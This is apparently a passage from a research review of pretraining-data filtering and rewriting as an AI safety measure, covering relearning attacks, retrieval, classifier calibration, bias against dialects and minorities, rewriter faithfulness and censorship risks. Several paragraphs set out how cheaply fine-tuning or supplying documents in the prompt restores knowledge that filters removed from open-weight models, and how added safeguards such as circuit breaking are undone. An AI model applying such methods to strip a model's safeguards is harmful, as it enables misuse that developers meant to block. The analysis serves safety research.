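Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the subject that a filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* mainly shows that restoring the knowledge this way takes much longer after filtering than after other treatments. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text restored none of the filtered models' proxy knowledge,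 but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a treatment applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

Overcoming this resistance costs little, though. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of those long training runs would cost about $50 in computing time. When their own filtered protein models were trained on the sequences the filter had removed, even the largest recovered completely for less than $80. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to be enormously higher to stop a determined group.

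*Deep Ignorance* accepts that extra computing adds little to an attacker's costs, but argues that good data may be the real obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000, and the paper argues that hazardous texts should be harder to assemble because that takes expertise. This is plausible, but a filter can only delete text that the developer was able to collect, and most of that text is still on the web. The attacker lacks a sorted collection, and language models are making sorting cheaper. The protein result probably shows the easiest case for an attacker, since the deleted sequences were already labelled in a public database.

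### Looking the information up

*Deep Ignorance* tested how well filtered models use information in the prompt, using 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented most of this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both gave the model the abstract and trained it further on the subject.

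The test mostly measured reading comprehension, because the abstract contained the answer. Planning a long piece of work from a dozen papers takes more than reading comprehension, and a model without background knowledge might do it badly. Looking up information does make filtering less effective, but how much less is unknown, because no published experiment has compared filtered and unfiltered models on such a task.

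O'Brien (2026) no longer accepts the paper's argument that a model with a search tool adds little to what a person could find alone. The argument made sense for chatbots that answered questions, but agents now find the facts and also do the work. O'Brien's example is programming, where someone who already knows how to code still gets enormous help from agents that run experiments around the clock. O'Brien now worries that the paper made filtering look too promising, and thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve.

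Developers can restrict look-up by hosted models but not by open-weight ones. People can use a hosted model only through the developer's service, so the developer can block searches on some subjects, check what the model retrieves, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. The developer loses these controls once the weights are public, because anyone can then connect the model to a search engine or give it a folder of papers without being monitored. Filtering is therefore most needed for open-weight models, where look-up is also hardest to prevent.

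If a hosted model's other safeguards fail, a model that has to look up dangerous information is probably less useful to an attacker than one that learned it in training. Classifiers that check conversations will miss some requests, and thieves who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. The argument against filtering hosted models is that a developer gains little from it if the model can still use dangerous documents, and doesn't seem to need it if other safeguards prevent that. The second part of this argument assumes that those safeguards always work.

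### A separate model for vetted experts

A developer that hosts its model can also delete widely without taking the science away from everyone. O'Brien suggested in the reply to Wei that a developer could pretrain one model on filtered text and make two versions from it. More than 99% of users would get a general version, with knowledge up to perhaps the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train the other version further on the deleted text and offer it only to registered experts, such as biologists. The proposal assumes that the benefits of dual-use knowledge go mainly to a small group of scientists, while most of the risk comes from the general public. That seems reasonable for weapons-related biology, but much less so for computer security, which millions of programmers need.

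The developer would not have to train the second version from scratch. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that a developer could teach a filtered model the deleted material reasonably efficiently. Easy relearning makes filtering fragile in an open-weight model, but it is an advantage here because only the developer can retrain the model.

In a footnote, *Deep Ignorance* proposes an alternative that needs only one model. A provider could keep dual-use documents in a database and let the filtered model consult it only for trusted users. This uses the look-up weakness and avoids training an expert model that someone could steal. The database would still need guarding, as would the store of deleted text in O'Brien's version.

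Either arrangement makes broad deletion easier to accept, because biologists can still get what the general model lacks. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because it cannot restrict who downloads an expert version.

### How wide the deletion should be

The strongest published results come from broad, imprecise deletion. They do not show that deleting only the procedures would work, and Wei's account is a reason to expect it would not.

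A standard WMDP score would not show whether a filter that targets only dangerous knowledge had worked. WMDP tests proxy knowledge, which such a filter would leave in, so even a perfect one might hardly change the score. Judging it properly would require tests of the dangerous knowledge itself, which few organisations can safely write or hold.

For now, the evidence favours deleting more than the definition of the hazardous core covers, including the specialised technical literature around the procedures. General biology and most news, history and policy discussion can stay, because the two-tier filters kept much of the text that merely mentioned the subject and worked about as well.

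Deleting more need not reduce the amount of hateful or frightening text that the pipeline rewrites. In the example of the magician's memoir, a narrow cut removes the angle of the mirror, and a wide cut also removes technical articles on stage mirrors from the rest of the corpus. Either way, the pipeline still rewrites the passages that express the magician's contempt for the audience.

The margin should be widest for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot correct a mistake after release. A hosted model can reasonably have a narrower margin if its developer monitors its use and controls what it can look up.

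## What each kind of mistake costs

Deleting a wide margin of text around the hazardous detail protects the public but disadvantages people who had a use for the deleted text. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, whom it harms and whether the developer can correct it after training.

| Mistake | Who bears the cost | Can the developer repair it after training? |
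|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text kept | Possible victims of an attack, most of whom may never use the model | Partly in a hosted model, hardly at all in an open-weight one |
| Hazardous text rewritten | The same people | No more easily, and the new wording makes the text harder to find |
| Harmless discussion deleted | People who need the subject, and the groups who wrote the text or appear in it | Usually, by training on the deleted text or supplying it in the prompt |
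| Harmless discussion rewritten | Readers who get wrong or incomplete details, and writers whose voice disappears | Only if the developer kept the originals |
| Hateful text kept | People whom the model insults | Largely, by later training or by filtering the output |

The first two mistakes are the hardest to fix, because attackers can remove safeguards added later and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

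Wrongful deletion is easier to repair, because filtered models like those in *Deep Ignorance* can still use facts in the prompt. A doctor can fill a gap in a model's knowledge by pasting in an article, but only after noticing the gap. No prompt will make a model fluent in a dialect that was rare in its training data. Jerry Wei expects broad filtering to make models less useful across a whole science, and repairing that would take further training.

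Hateful text is the least harmful kind to keep by mistake, at least for a developer who controls the finished model and can filter its output. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared filtering the training text with filtering the output. Models with 1.4 billion parameters continued harmless openings 25 times each, and the researchers counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. The rate was 44% for a model trained on ordinary web text and 17% for one trained on the most strictly filtered text. Filtering only the output, by generating up to four candidates for each continuation and choosing one that a classifier rated as clean, reduced the rate to 5%. Doing both reduced it to 1%. These figures come from an automatic scorer, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the output filter.

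### When to delete and when to rewrite

Suppose that a passage has a harmful tone, so the pipeline will either delete it or rewrite it, and that *p* is the probability that it also contains hazardous detail. Let *b* be the cost of rewriting a hazardous passage, *a* the cost of deleting a harmless one and *c* the cost of rewriting a harmless one. ("Harmless" here means only that the passage has no hazardous detail.) Deleting a hazardous passage is correct and costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

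- Delete: (1 − *p*)*a*
- Rewrite: *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*

Deletion is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Moving the terms in 1 − *p* to one side gives (1 − *p*)(*a* − *c*) < *pb*, and solving for *p* gives the rule:

*p* > (*a* − *c*) / (*a* − *c* + *b*)

The rule assumes that deleting a harmless passage does more damage than rewriting it (*a* > *c*). Otherwise, there would be no reason to rewrite anything.

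With *a* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *b* = 100, the threshold is 0.8 / 100.8, or about 0.8%. The pipeline should delete any passage with more than a 0.8% chance of being hazardous, even though that can mean deleting 125 harmless passages for every hazardous one.

The threshold depends mostly on *b*. It rises to 7.4% if *b* is 10 and falls to 0.08% if *b* is 1,000. Changing *c* makes much less difference. With *b* at 100, the threshold is 1.0% for a perfect rewriter (*c* = 0) and 0.5% for a poor one (*c* = 0.5). For a passage with a neutral tone, the choice is between deleting and keeping it, and the same formula applies with *c* set to 0 and *b* as the penalty for keeping hazardous text.

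The rule can give absurd results if a curator treats *a* as fixed. *Deep Ignorance* labeled just under 1% of the web documents as containing proxy knowledge. If all proxy knowledge counted as hazardous, a random document's chance of being hazardous would exceed the 0.8% threshold, and the rule would delete the entire corpus before any classifier had run. But *a* rises as the filter widens, because each deleted article leaves fewer substitutes for the next.

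The mildest filter that Welbl and colleagues tested kept 85% of the documents and raised the model's loss on the least toxic text from 2.30 to 2.33. The strictest kept 22% and raised that loss to 2.47. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted web text overall about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text.

### What a threshold of 0.0105 implies

The two-tier filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted documents that scored above 0.0105. That pipeline never rewrote anything, so *c* is 0 and *b* is the cost of keeping a hazardous document. If the scores were true probabilities, the threshold would imply a cost ratio of:

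*b* / *a* = (1 − 0.0105) / 0.0105 ≈ 94

The researchers chose the threshold based on the share of text it removed. That choice implies that keeping one hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one, though the researchers did not make that judgment themselves.

The scores are probably not true probabilities either. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 1% of the texts scoring 0.01 are hazardous, and 70% of those scoring 0.7. A classifier can lose calibration when it moves to a different mix of text. About a third of the documents used to train this one contained proxy knowledge, compared with about 11% of the web documents that the blocklist passed to it. If the two sets differed in no other way, the correction would be to multiply the odds from the score by the ratio of the odds in the two sets:

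0.0106 × (0.129 / 0.517) ≈ 0.0026

A score of 0.0105 would then mean a probability of about 0.26% and imply a cost ratio of about 380 to 1. The right correction is probably smaller, because the training set included almost 60,000 web documents of the same kind. Still, the same threshold can imply very different cost ratios depending on how someone interprets the score.

Calibration can fail even when a classifier's developers have worked on it. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer trained on online comments, gives scores meant as probabilities. Welbl and colleagues asked people to judge text that Perspective had scored above 0.75. After strong measures against toxicity, most of this text was not toxic, because the measures had removed the real toxicity and left the scorer's mistakes. Nearly a third of the most strictly filtered model's text that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".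 The second hazard check in a hybrid pipeline will have the same problem, since most of the hazardous text should already be gone when it runs. A curator should expect most of its alarms to be false and, given the size of *b*, delete the flagged text anyway.

To calibrate a hazard classifier, a curator can have experts label texts that score near the threshold and count how many are hazardous. This takes a lot of labels. Among 500 texts, the experts should find about four hazardous ones if the true rate is 0.8% and about one if it is 0.2%, but chance could easily produce the same count at either rate.

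The rule also works less well when facts are repeated, because it considers each text separately. Suppose 20 documents explain the same dangerous fact and a model could learn it from any one of them. Deleting the twentieth is worth the full 100 only if the other 19 have been removed too. If the filter misses each of those independently 5% of the time, the chance that all 19 have been removed is 38%, so the deletion is worth about 38 on average and the threshold rises to 2.1%. But if the documents are near-copies, which a filter tends to treat alike, that chance is close to 95% and the threshold stays at about 0.8%. The right threshold for a document therefore depends on errors elsewhere in the corpus. Grouping documents by the fact they contain, and making one decision for each group, would avoid much of the problem.

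### Whose text a filter deletes

The cost of deleting harmless text doesn't fall evenly. Much of the early evidence concerns C4, a corpus of web pages collected in April 2019. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms, which someone had first compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the corpus with and without this step. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. (They estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets.)

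Much of the deleted text was not what the list was meant to remove. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted documents by subject and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. By their counts, the list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

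Methods that detoxify a model after training can have a similar bias. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four of them to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Among inoffensive tweets, one steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on those in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often names the group it attacks, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity.

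Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern when they filtered training text. Their unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more on sentences about the women. It also raised the loss more on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans.

Those three studies are from 2021, and their filters and models are old. *What Are They Filtering Out?*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, sorted their methods into eight categories and tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table gives the share of mentions of named people that four of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" people include members of minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

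| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Simple toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

The losses to the harm filters are small next to the 42% in C4. Some of the gap between women and men also reflects what the filters were for, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. The choice of filter matters a good deal, because another classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the simple toxicity classifier flagged. Outsiders often can't tell which filter a developer used, because recent technical reports tend to describe filtering vaguely or not at all.

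A loss may come mainly from a quality filter rather than a harm filter. The quality classifier removed far more text than any of the harm filters, and it removed men at a higher rate. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduces a dataset of queer slang, compared how well a small model predicted sentences containing the slang with the scores that the model's data pipeline would have given those sentences. Quality scores made a significant difference but toxicity scores did not, so the researchers suspect that quality filters had removed this kind of text. A curator who checks only the hazard and toxicity filters could miss the cause of a loss.

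The annotators in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* came close to estimating the costs that the decision rule needs. They decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences and could describe the harms of keeping it and of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Their reasons included the loss of a political viewpoint (54 sentences), of a group's representation (37) and of first-person testimony (16). The 88.5% figure is rough because there were only two annotators, both students, and the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

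In a hybrid pipeline, abusive language alone never leads to deletion, so most of the groups in these studies would keep more of their text. But the stance classifier would have the same biases. If it mistakes African American English for hostility, the pipeline will send the text to a rewriter, which will probably return it in standard English. The document survives and still mentions the same people, so an audit that only counts documents or names would not reveal the loss of the dialect.

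### What mass rewriting does to text

Rewriting can also damage text that the classifiers sorted correctly, for example by adding invented facts. *RePro* (2025), a method for rewriting web pages faithfully, shows how earlier rewriters handled a short list of facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915. The rewriter from *Recycling the Web* added loosely related material, including the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. That addition is true and fairly relevant, but a rewriter could add false material to the corpus in the same way.

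Training the rewriter to be faithful greatly reduces the number of unfaithful rewrites. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model that put 1,000 web documents into new formats. Without special training, 34.8% of the results were faithful to the original. Training that rewarded only quality raised the figure to 55.0%, and adding a reward for faithfulness raised it to 96.1%. At that rate, a pipeline that rewrote 10 million documents would still produce about 390,000 unfaithful ones.

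Short posts may be the hardest to rewrite faithfully. In *Recycling the Web*, the rewrites that differed most from their originals often came from short texts with little content or from loose collections such as product listings. The model had little to work from, so it made up more of the text. A hybrid pipeline would rewrite many insults and short rants, which give a rewriter just as little material.

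Rewriters also leave out details. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), raters compared scientific abstracts with versions rewritten by language models. Two raters independently noted lost details, changed notation and abbreviations that the rewrites no longer defined. GPT-5 made 21 of 40 abstracts longer, while Llama 4 Maverick lengthened only 7. A developer who changes rewriting models halfway through a corpus will therefore change its style.

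Rewriting also reduces the variety of wording. *Recycling the Web* found the widest range of words in raw web pages, a narrower range in the output of its own rewriter, and the narrowest in pages rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. But the Wikipedia-style versions stayed closer to the original meaning than the rewriter's output did, which suggests that a curator may have to give up some variety to get accuracy.

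A hybrid pipeline rewrites only a small part of the corpus, so it should reduce overall variety only slightly, but it could greatly reduce variety within certain subjects. If one model rewrites nearly every first-hand expression of extremist resentment, the model trained on the corpus will learn about that resentment mostly from text in the rewriter's style. It may then be worse at recognising real examples, which it would need to do for content moderation. Using several rewriting models and leaving a sample of the originals in place would limit the damage.

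A curator could measure the loss of voice with a test from *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026). The paper tested how well a classifier could still identify authors' native languages after language models had rewritten their scientific abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency. The same test would work with dialects, and would detect loss that a count of documents misses.

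### The censorship objection

A pipeline that deletes some ideas and changes the tone of others could work just as well for a censor. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the methods researchers use to make models safe work for whatever purpose their owner chooses. They distinguish censorship, which makes information unavailable, from manipulation, which distorts what people believe, often without their knowing. Deletion could be used for censorship and rewriting for manipulation. A censor would only have to replace "endorses murder" with "criticises the government" in the stance classifier's rules and could leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

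Ball and Hackemann say that filtering training text takes more money and expertise than the other methods they discuss, and they consider its effects the most fundamental. They cite press reports that Chinese companies remove politically "problematic" information from training data and build lists of forbidden keywords. They also report that Western models have shown signs of self-censorship when prompted in simplified Chinese, apparently because the available text in that language reflects state control. A rewritten corpus could spread one developer's judgments in the same way if others trained on it without knowing its history, which is a good reason to label every rewritten document.

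The objection is stronger against rewriting than against deleting weapons-relevant procedures. Few people have a political interest in whether a step is missing from instructions for making a weapon, but deciding which attitudes a text should condemn is partly a political choice. A deletion may also leave a noticeable gap in what the model can answer, while a rewrite leaves no such gap because it replaces one view with another.

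Publishing the criteria would answer part of the objection. A developer has a security reason to withhold the detailed examples in its hazard guide, but not its rules on stance. It could also publish how often its classifiers flag text about different groups, as *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* recommends for word lists.

It would also help to limit rewriting to a short list of content, such as calls for violence and contempt for whole groups of people, and leave unpopular opinions unchanged. But the list could grow. Ball and Hackemann warn that a government could extend the meaning of "harmful content", perhaps on the pretext of national security.

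Outside auditors could check whether the developer follows its own rules if they had the deletion log and a sample of originals with their rewrites. They could also test the pipeline by submitting equally heated passages from opposing political sides and comparing how often it rewrites each. Ball and Hackemann note that the EU's AI Act already requires developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and they suggest extending that duty.

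None of this would restrain a government that is itself the censor. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge the problem and propose public tests that measure suppression and bias from a model's answers alone, and enough competition that people can choose another model. People know when they can't use a model, but they may not know that its training text has changed. This weakens a reply that Ball and Hackemann also consider, that the danger is exaggerated because a government can ban the models it dislikes, as China has done.

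The objection is a good reason to think rewriting needs more outside scrutiny than any other part of the pipeline, even though its mistakes are less dangerous. It isn't a reason to leave weapons procedures in a corpus, and the people who raise it don't want safety research to stop.

### Costs that nobody has measured

The most important number in the decision rule, *b*, is a guess. None of the studies discussed here estimates how much harm one surviving hazardous passage does, or whether a rewritten procedure is more useful to an attacker than the original. Testing either directly would require training a model on dangerous text.

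It is also unclear who is harmed when a hazard filter makes a mistake, because the evidence on minorities comes from filters for toxicity, obscenity and quality. *Deep Ignorance* removed an article about an epidemic in West Africa. Filtering like this could weaken a model's knowledge of the places where outbreaks are most common, but the paper does not break down its deletions by region.

The harm from deleting or rewriting harmless text would be easier to estimate. The annotators in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* considered what would happen if a sentence were kept or deleted. Researchers could ask a larger and more varied group the same question, then show them a rewritten version and ask what harm would come from replacing the original with it. The answers would give rough values for *a* and *c* without exposing anyone to hazardous detail.
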